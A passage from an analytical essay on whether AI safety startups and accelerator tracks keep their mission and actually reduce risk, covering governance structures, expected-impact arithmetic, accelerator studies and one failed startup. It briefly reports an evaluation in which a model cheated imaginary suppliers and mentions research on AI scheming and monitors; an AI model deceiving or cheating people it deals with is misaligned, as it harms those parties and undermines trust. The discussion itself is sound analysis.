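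These results apply only partly to AI. A microfinance lender's customers are the people it is supposed to help, so a lender that neglects them loses some business. An AI safety company is supposed to protect the public but sells to laboratories and banks, so it can drift further from that purpose without losing a sale. Loan size also gives a rough measure of whether a microfinance lender is keeping to its purpose. AI safety has no comparable measure, so an outsider would find it harder to tell that a company had drifted.

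The concern about depending on a few sources of money applies better to these companies. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, a theoretical paper, names heavy reliance on one provider of resources as a cause of drift. A testing company with two or three laboratories as customers has this problem, but so does a charity with a single large donor.

Apollo Research shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI safety company has drifted from its mission. When it became a company in January 2026, it described its mission as reducing extreme risks from frontier AI and said it would build "AGI safety products". By September it described its mission on its website as "secure AI development and deployment" and its product as "an AI security tool". The new wording is closer to what corporate buyers already have a budget for. But on the same page Apollo says it is studying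 how AI systems scheme and advising governments on loss of control, so the wording may have changed more than the work.

### Does revenue keep a company honest?

In March 2026, Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby argued for safety companies in BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups*. Landes runs BlueDot's community work, and Mawby, a graduate of its Incubator Week, was building a safety company. They accept that markets are "terrible at pricing safety", but think companies may still be the best way to get safety tools widely used.

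Their central argument is that revenue tests whether work is useful. A research group can survive for years by persuading grant-makers, they write, even if nobody uses its results. A company whose product doesn't sell finds out quickly. This is an advantage for tools that customers can judge, such as a filter that stops planted instructions. It is much weaker for protection against rare disasters, because customers can't easily judge how good that protection is.

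*Don't default to nonprofit* also favours companies, but it treats revenue as a proxy for impact and warns that investors may see revenue as the goal. This difference would matter if a company found that its best-selling product did little for safety.

Landes and Mawby then compare the money available to companies and charities. Venture investors put an estimated $190 billion into AI in 2025, and one young company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety grant-makers give in a year. A company can also go to another investor if one loses interest, while charities have fewer funders to turn to, which became a problem when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022. The fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, according to *Why AI safety should be for-profit*.

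The comparison makes venture capital look more useful to safety companies than it is, because hardly any of the $190 billion was on offer to them. The relevant figure for a founder is how much investors would put into a product that reduces a large risk. HelmGuard raised $7.3 million for software that mostly saves banks paperwork, which is probably a better guide than the amount Flapping Airplanes raised.

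Their boldest claim is that mission drift is often good, because a founder's first idea may be bad and customers will reveal it. Founders do need to change their minds, but customers push just as hard for a change of purpose as for a change of product. A company that drops one method of catching deceptive AI agents and tries a better one has corrected a mistake. If it stops working on deception because sales teams will pay for faster agents, it has changed its purpose to reach a better market.

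The essay's historical examples are also of limited use to startups. Volvo developed the three-point seatbelt and gave away the patent, which Landes and Mawby say saved about a million lives. But Volvo was an established carmaker, and a startup that gave up revenue for safety in the same way might not survive until its next funding round.

Some readers were unconvinced. One replied that safety companies had a very bad record of keeping to their purpose and almost inevitably made things worse. The standard example is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015, set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Roughly half of its safety researchers left that year, according to the same essay. Critics also cite Anthropic, which started as a safety company and now builds some of the world's most capable models.

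The authors replied that they didn't know of enough examples to call this a pattern. They agreed that Anthropic was speeding up frontier AI, but said it had also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They wondered whether the problem was specific to AI labs, which need far more money than a company selling monitoring software.

They are right about the numbers. Suppose that three out of five known safety companies had lost their purpose. Even if those five were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample wouldn't be random, because people remember OpenAI and forget a ten-person company that quietly switched to selling customer service software. But the lack of good evidence doesn't show that safety companies keep their purpose, and the essay concedes that "many startups which begin with a strong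 safety thesis will drift".

*Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, another forum post, argues that companies rarely make large pivots once they operate at scale, and that small changes shouldn't reduce their impact much. But accelerators work with companies long before that stage. HelmGuard, for example, moved from cybersecurity to compliance within 17 months of its demo day.

Small changes can also add up. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, warning that "it's very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment". He later turned his organisation into a company, so he evidently considers the danger manageable.

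Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, thinks founders should try a non-profit first. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org?* she writes that customers "massively distort" an organisation's incentives, while donors distort them slightly, because donors usually want to improve the world too. A commenter added that the typical failed non-profit achieves nothing, whereas a failed safety company may do harm.

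### Magnitude times direction

Petersson, of Andon Labs, argues for size by saying that impact equals magnitude times direction. Magnitude is how much a project changes the world, and direction is whether the change is good. He thinks some people in AI safety care so much about direction that they choose work that is certainly good but too small to matter. The two interns who ran Entrepreneurs First's hackathon used the same formula to urge safety researchers to start companies.

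Suppose a project such as independent alignment research is certain to do 1 unit of good, while a large company will do either 20 units of good or 20 units of harm. If the company's chance of doing good is *p*, its expected impact is 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 20. This is greater than the project's 1 unit only if *p* is above 52.5%.

This sounds like a low bar, but it assumes that the possible harm is no larger than the possible good. If the good is *B* and the harm is *H*, the company is the better choice only when *p* is above (1 + *H*) / (*B* + *H*). With *B* fixed at 20, the required chance rises quickly:

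| Harm if the company goes wrong | Chance of doing good needed to beat the safe project |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 52.5% |
| 40 | 68% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 200 | 91% |

A monitoring company that gives customers false confidence could easily do more harm than a good one prevents. It might lead them to give dangerous systems much more power, while a good one might make catastrophe slightly less likely.

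Most startups also fail before they become large. If the company has a one in ten chance of reaching full size and otherwise has no impact, its expected impact is a tenth of 40*p* − 20. It then beats the safe project only if *p* is above 75%, even when the potential good and harm are equal in size.

Greater size barely lowers the required chance of doing good. If the company were certain to grow large enough to do 200 units of good or harm instead of 20, the required chance would only fall from 52.5% to 50.25%. No founder can estimate a new technology's chance of doing good to within two percentage points, and founders have strong reasons to be optimistic about their own.

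Petersson admits that direction also gets worse as a company grows. Fast growth makes it hard to hire only people who share the mission, and it gives votes to investors who put profit first. For example, a founder might have the choice to stay at a magnitude of 5 with an 80% chance of doing good, or grow to 20 with a 55% chance. If the company would otherwise do equal harm, the expected impact is 3 for the small company and 2 for the large one, so growing would be a mistake.

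Petersson calls his preference for magnitude an "uninformed intuition". He suggests that a founder can still give away the money if things go wrong. That helps only if the donations do more good than the company did harm.

In the discussion of their essay, Landes and Mawby added that AI companies spend perhaps 250 times as much on capabilities as anyone spends on safety, so finding strongly positive projects matters more than avoiding slightly negative ones. The imbalance makes a good safety company more valuable, but the formula must also include the harm done by bad ones, which the imbalance doesn't reduce.

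### Charters, votes and customers

Founders have tried several ways to protect their company's direction as it grows. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) examines the protections OpenAI and Anthropic use and concludes that they are fragile and usually too costly for ordinary startups.

Becoming a public benefit corporation is the easiest option, and it is easy to undo. Elon Musk set up his AI company xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023. The company dropped the status in May 2024, which went unnoticed until CNBC reported it the following year (MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). The status obliges directors to weigh a stated public benefit against profit, but Weiss thinks it adds little even when a company keeps it. Directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will pay off in the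 long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. He also fears the unusual form puts off investors, but Chen and Mezzanotti's figures suggest this effect is small.

OpenAI tried something stronger by putting its business under the control of a non-profit parent and limiting what investors could earn. Early investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI gave up the caps to raise more money, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. It completed the change in late 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation. The non-profit still oversees the business and was due to receive a stake worth roughly $130 billion (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025)).

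Weiss doubts that the caps had much effect on investors' behaviour. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a startup's technology and staff, and a cap on profits doesn't limit those benefits. A capped investor also gains less by waiting, so may be less willing to give up money now for safety later.

Anthropic has kept formal control from outside investors. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. In November, The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) said Anthropic was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

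This structure protects the founders' judgement, which isn't quite the same as protecting safety. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, and most had no safety mission. Anthropic's founders also have to agree with each other, because if most of them can't settle how to use their share of the vote, it follows the votes of the public shareholders.

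Anthropic's trust is supposed to guard the company's mission when the founders don't. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic) describes trustees with expertise in fields including AI safety. The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former central banker and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He adds that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

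Weiss's most important objection is that votes are only part of control, because whoever supplies a company's money or computing power also has influence. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. A company with commitments that large has to keep growing, no matter who elects its board.

Anthropic nevertheless refused on principle when the US Secretary of War demanded that it remove safeguards, even though a $200 million contract was at stake (*Why AI safety should be for-profit*). The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but the government also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which could have cost it far more.

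A startup leaving an accelerator has less bargaining power than Anthropic. Apollo has reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for independent "mission directors", who are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board has only three seats so far, so the first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, can warn of problems, but the other two directors can outvote him.

Luthien was a non-profit until it joined Seldon's second batch, which accepts only for-profit companies. *Luthien is transitioning to a public benefit corporation* also attributes the change to slow grants and the need to ship products quickly. The founders' shares carry seven times the normal votes. If they started with all the shares and sold 20% of the company in each of four rounds, they would own 41% of it but still have about 83% of the votes. Their real power would be smaller, because investors can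 ask for vetoes or refuse to fund the company. Luthien's charter allows for an independent mission director, but the founders have put off the appointment without setting a deadline.

None of these protections affects who the customers are. A founder who holds every vote still has to pay salaries, and will be drawn to whatever sells. Choosing customers who would suffer the harm themselves, or who must prove something to a regulator, may therefore protect a company's purpose better than a charter does. Andon's first customers, the AI laboratories, were of this kind, but with Pion it is now seeking ordinary business owners. There is no public sign that an investor pushed for the change.

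## Do these companies make the world safer?

An AI safety company can keep its purpose for years without preventing any harm. Its product may not work, or a laboratory may release something similar for free. To have made the world safer, a company has to meet four conditions:

1. Its product works against a serious harm.
2. Somebody uses the product where that harm could occur.
3. Without the company, the protection would have come later or not at all.
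4. The company does not add as much risk elsewhere as it removes.

If each condition were 70% likely and independent of the others, a company would have a 24% chance of meeting all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

When many customers want a product, it spreads quickly, but other founders see the same demand and would probably have built it soon anyway. A founder who builds something hardly anyone wants to pay for is adding something new, but it may go unused. Accelerators select for demand, so their companies are more likely to build products that would have existed soon anyway than products that go unused.

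### Six companies

The table applies the conditions to companies from the programmes described so far. "Shown" means someone outside the company and its backers has confirmed the point. "Claimed" means only the company or its backers say so. "Unknown" means nobody seems to have published evidence either way.

| Company and programme | Works against a serious harm | In use | Sooner than otherwise | No equal risk added |
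|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelmGuard, Entrepreneurs First | Claimed | Claimed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Coordinal Research, 5050's AI track | Claimed | No | No | Unknown |
| Andon Labs, Y Combinator | Claimed | Shown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9 Mothers, Y Combinator | Claimed | Claimed | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepTrust, Google | Claimed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lucid Computing, Seldon | Claimed | Claimed | Unknown | Unknown |

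HelmGuard is only a possible member of the def/acc cohort. According to Coverager's *HelmGuard raises $7.3 million*, its agents monitor the behaviour of other AI agents and collect compliance evidence. The monitoring strengthens its claim to address a serious harm. DeepTrust, which was in Google's 2025 cybersecurity cohort, secures voice calls against AI-enabled attacks (Joyce, 2025, *16 startups using AI to make our world safer*). Coordinal, which tried to automate AI safety research, wound down in 2026. Both of its "no" entries rest on its founder's account.

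Andon is the only company rated "shown", because Anthropic has publicly described the shop the two ran together. Andon's tests do find misbehaviour, such as a model cheating imaginary suppliers, but the claim that such behaviour could lead to serious harm still rests on Andon's own argument.

Rival work suggests that some version of several of these companies' products would have existed anyway, though perhaps a worse or later one. Nvidia has developed its own location check, other researchers have built tests in which AI runs a shop, and Y Combinator funded three counter-drone companies in one season. Added risk is the hardest factor to assess, because no company has a reason to look for it. DeepTrust probably adds the least, since a tool that detects attacks on calls gives an attacker little except a way to test his fakes.

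### Do accelerators create success or select it?

An accelerator that admits the best 2% of its applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Researchers therefore compare the companies that got in with those that almost did.

*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studies Start-Up Chile, a government programme that brings founders to Santiago for six months. Judges score the applicants, and the programme takes about 100 in each round. The paper compares companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it. These should be very similar, so a sudden jump in later results at the cut-off is probably due to the programme. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

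The data covered 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. Participants received a place to work and about $40,000, and gave up no shares. The researchers found no evidence that these two benefits alone affected fundraising, size or survival.

Then 276 participants competed for places in a smaller school within the programme, and 59 got in. The school offered monthly meetings with staff and industry experts, introductions at public events, and publicity. Attending it increased the average amount of money a company raised within about five years from $37,000 to $112,000, and the average staff from 0.9 people to 1.8.

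The study's sample is small, and Leatherbee was on the programme's advisory board at the time. The study also can't separate the effect of what founders learned from the effect of the prestige of being chosen. But it suggests that Clifford's advice and contacts were probably worth more to the def/acc founders than Microsoft's cloud credits.

*Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) studied four cohorts at three leading American accelerators in 2011 and 2012. It compared the 45 companies admitted from more than 3,100 applicants with 217 that reached the second-to-last round. The directors could hardly tell the two groups apart, and one described a selection meeting that lasted seven and a half hours.

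In three of the four cohorts, the accepted companies raised between 47% and 171% more than the near misses over the next two to three years. But some accelerators made no difference to certain outcomes or made them worse. The accelerators had not ranked the near misses, so the researchers adjusted for differences they could observe, such as the founders' education and experience. If the directors chose companies partly for strengths the researchers couldn't observe, the estimates would be too high.

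Larger studies differ on how common the benefits are. *Poised for growth* (Assenova and Amit, 2024) used data on 23,364 applicants to accelerators around the world. Among the 8,580 that passed the first screening, the 4,020 that took part had more revenue, investment and staff on average a year later than the rest. *Beyond Demo Day* (Baek and Hegde, 2026) linked about 750,000 American startups to 329 accelerators and found that most accelerators had a negative effect, while a few produced large gains. NYU Stern's *Most Startup Accelerators Destroy Value* puts the harmful share at 60% to 80%.

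Both findings could be true. If seven in ten programmes reduced their companies' results by 5% and the other three raised them by 50%, the average effect would be an 11.5% gain. Baek and Hegde's best group includes Y Combinator, Techstars and Endless Frontier Labs, which Hegde founded and directs. Founders therefore have better evidence for joining Y Combinator than for joining a typical accelerator, whatever the theme of its track.

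Assenova and Amit also found that companies gained more revenue when their cohort came from one industry, where founders could share detailed knowledge, and more investment when the cohort was mixed. Companies in a def/acc cohort share a theme but not an industry. A company that makes biological sensors can learn little about customers from one that protects voice agents, so a def/acc cohort may perform like a mixed one.

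Accelerators also lead some companies to shut down. In *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?*, Yu found that accelerated companies close earlier and more often than others, and have raised less money when they do. Investors therefore lose less, and the founders are free to try something else. The effect on safety is mixed, because founders usually find out whether anyone will pay for the product before they find out whether it reduces a risk.

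González-Uribe, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) found in *Managerial Springboards* that employees of accelerated startups later moved into management more often and earned higher wages, even when the startup had failed. A safety track could similarly train people, but some of them would take those skills to companies that don't work on safety.

### Why revenue and funding do not measure safety

These studies measure commercial results such as investment, staff, web traffic and survival. Hallen and colleagues report that accelerator directors also used fundraising as their main measure. An accelerator that makes its companies larger increases both the good done by useful ones and the harm done by dangerous ones.

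Revenue can even rise because the world has become more dangerous. Suppose a security company's customers face 100 attacks a year and its product stops half of them. If attacks triple, frightened businesses might double the company's sales. The product would then stop 150 attacks instead of 50, which makes it more useful, but the number that succeed would also rise from 50 to 150. Anyone who used sales to measure safety would wrongly conclude that the world had become safer.

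Investment is further still from safety, because it reflects what investors think a company will earn years from now.

Landes and Mawby, who called revenue a reality check in BlueDot Impact's essay, have a better argument for commercial products: "If companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety." A regulator can hardly require every hospital to monitor its AI agents if nobody sells a monitor. On this view, a small company with a working product could matter a great deal because it makes a law practical. The regulator would still need evidence from the company that the monitor works, which sales figures don't provide.

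They also compare AI safety to preventing card fraud. A payment passes through a shop's terminal, a processor, a card network and a bank, and any of them can stop it. A request to an AI application similarly passes through filters, monitoring software and the model's own safeguards, so companies outside the laboratories can add protection.

How much these companies add to safety depends on whether their products fail independently. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. If they all rely on the same underlying model, an attack that gets past one may get past the others. Close to one attack in ten could then still get through, leaving a customer who bought from three companies barely safer than with one.

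### What makes a startup "net positive"

Jacques Thibodeau, then a co-founder of Coordinal, raised the problem of added risk in April 2025. He had spent three years getting contradictory advice. People told him that an evaluation company would only be doing the laboratories' homework, and that automated research was just another way of making AI more capable. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, Thibodeau (2025) offers questions instead of a fixed test:

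- Is a company still harmful if it brings powerful AI slightly closer but solves a central problem in controlling it?
- Are some products harmful whoever makes them? His candidates include training environments for AI agents and tests of how well AI can do AI research.
- What are the best examples to follow, and the worst to avoid?
- Which form of organisation helps?

A commenter proposed sorting companies by what they do. Interpretability, alignment, evaluations and security would count as positive. Building human-level AI without a serious commitment to safety would be negative, as would hastening its arrival with no benefit in return. Companies that apply AI to a particular task, such as making images, would be neutral or debatable. A founder can use this list quickly, but it classifies a company by its field. Every security company in Google's cohort would count as positive, including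 one that tunes firewalls, and so would an evaluation company whose tests mainly helped developers make their models more capable.

Another commenter thought it was fairly easy for a company to be net positive, since it need only do more good than harm. Most ordinary technology startups would qualify. He thought it was much harder to be substantially good for safety. A track that advertises safety should be held to the harder standard, because a founder doesn't need a special track to start a harmless company.

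Thibodeau's question about speed requires weighing how much a company's work reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe against how much risk it adds by bringing powerful AI closer. Suppose the work would reduce the risk by one percentage point, and each lost month of preparation would raise it by half a point. The company would do good on balance if it brought powerful AI one month closer, but harm if it brought it three months closer. Nobody knows the real numbers, so two people who agree about everything a company does can still disagree about whether it should exist, because they differ on how much risk a lost month adds.

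Some safety products might speed up AI by making it more reliable. A reader of Landes and Mawby's essay argued that AI's mistakes slow its spread considerably, and that a company that fixes them removes this limit. One of the essay's authors replied that money and national security drive the race far more than any safety technique does. That is probably true of the laboratories, but it is less convincing for a bank, which may well be waiting for a good monitor before it lets AI agents move money.

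### Arriving a few months earlier

If somebody else would eventually build the same product, a company's contribution is the time it saves. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that even a little time can matter for AI tools that help people foresee dangers, reach agreements or defend against specific threats. They accept that the market will produce most valuable tools soon after they become possible, so nobody is likely to bring one forward by decades. The possible gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable tools, but many months or even years for those with weak commercial demand.

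Their main point is that a tool for finding and repairing software flaws is worth much more if it arrives before AI systems that can exploit those flaws. Suppose the tool would normally arrive in 12 months, and a startup brings it forward to nine. If the dangerous systems arrive in month 10, the tool now comes first. If they arrive in month four or month 20, the order stays the same. If they are equally likely to arrive at any time over two years, the three-month gain has a one in eight chance of changing the order (3 ÷ 24). If they arrive before month nine, the gain still shortens the unprotected period by three months.

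A one in eight chance of being ready for a disaster could easily justify a startup, but that figure is a best case that assumes the tool works and people install it immediately. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists other ways the benefit could be lost. Other companies might have built the tool anyway, or may slow their own work once a startup has stepped in. Automation may later make the work trivially easy to copy, and a new generation of AI may make it irrelevant.

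The appendices recommend choosing work that the market neglects or that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments. They also recommend good datasets over software built around a particular model, because the datasets remain useful when models change. This advice favours the kinds of company that were scarce in most of the accelerator cohorts. A startup that collects data on how pathogens spread through buildings would stay useful longer than yet another company that filters an agent's emails, but it would have more trouble attracting investors at demo day.

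Landes and Mawby are more optimistic that the market leaves gaps for new companies to fill. They point out that Stripe, founded in 2010, made online payments easy for programmers to add, although such payments had existed since the 1990s. Even in an obvious market, it could be years before another company did the job as well. Gaps in AI tools may close much faster, as Coordinal discovered.

### How Coordinal failed

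Coordinal wanted a researcher to be able to describe a safety experiment in a sentence and have AI agents run it. Automating safety research is one of the applications Forethought most wants to see sooner. In May 2026, Ronak Mehta, Coordinal's other co-founder, published an unusually frank account of the company's failure.

Mehta had been through MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and the specialist incubator Catalyze Impact. He and Thibodeau spent much of early 2025 on grant applications, none of which succeeded. They then raised $125,000 on a SAFE. Mehta estimates that more than half of such a sum goes on computing and contractors, and that the rest would cover two salaries in the San Francisco area for at most six months. They couldn't decide between a charity and a company until Mehta, tired of the question, spent a day registering a company.

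Coordinal joined 5050's AI safety stream in September 2025, months after the company began. Mehta, one of the participants, thought the programme was great. But he says that he and everyone else in the stream learned that they would have to make a massive sacrifice of their vision for safety to get strong funding, or else live on grants until they had a product that sold. He concluded that most of the safety work investors would fund was "security middleware", software that sits between an AI model and its users. This is one participant's view, but it describes HelmGuard, Parakeet and most of Google's eight agent companies fairly well.

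The founders separated in October, and Mehta parted from a second co-founder in January. He then made a last attempt to prove the technology on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. He raised the technology's average score from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. A score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, and the scores on three of the seven tasks were well above that. Around the same time he showed the product to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it. In April Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, declined to fund his $1 million budget.

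Mehta blames himself for much of this, saying he built too much, showed it to too few people, and tried to do three jobs at once. But his first lesson is about timing. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had come to include several of the things he built, and newer models matched his benchmark results without his software. He thinks AI labs will build most tools of this kind by default, faster than an outsider can.

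Landes and Mawby argue that startups have an advantage over research groups because they fail visibly, so others can learn from them. Coordinal's failure supports this only because Mehta chose to write about it. It shows that the product was hard to use and that the company had too little money. It does not show whether automated safety research would reduce the risk from AI, because the company closed before researchers could use the product to do any.

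### What a track would have to publish

An accelerator could make its safety track much easier to judge by keeping and publishing a few ordinary records:

- The applicants, including those it rejected. Judges would score safety and commercial promise separately, and the track would keep the list of near misses.
- Each company's purpose when it joined, and every later change of product, customer or ownership, including closures.
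- Adoption by laboratories, governments and other users. A pilot, a paid contract and a product in daily use would count separately.
- Incidents that the products found or prevented, along with false alarms and any harm the products caused.

With the list of near misses, researchers could repeat the comparison that Hallen and colleagues made, measuring safety instead of fundraising. Hallen and colleagues had difficulty getting data even on commercial results, because many accelerators kept no systematic records and staff had to search old emails. Confidentiality does not always prevent access. For *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make decisions?*, Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) obtained every application, judging score and signed contract from one of the largest American accelerators, as well as recordings of interviews. A safety track could give researchers the same access, with only anonymous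 totals published.

One track would still be too small to produce a clear answer. Suppose that 10% of companies that narrowly miss admission eventually sell a safety product that a laboratory or government relies on, and that joining the track raises this to 20%. A study would need about 200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten companies a cohort, one programme would need 20 cohorts. Entrepreneurs First, Fifty Years, Seldon and the others would have to record the same data and pool it.

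Prevented incidents are the hardest item to count, because an attack that never succeeds may leave no trace. A company with 40 customers could get around this with the kind of randomised trial Moulange wants, installing its product for 20 randomly chosen customers first and for the other 20 six months later. In the meantime, testers would attack both groups and compare how many attacks succeeded against each. The company would lose half a year's revenue from 20 customers, which is a lot to ask of a startup with 18 months of money left, so the accelerator or a grant-maker would probably have to pay for the trial.
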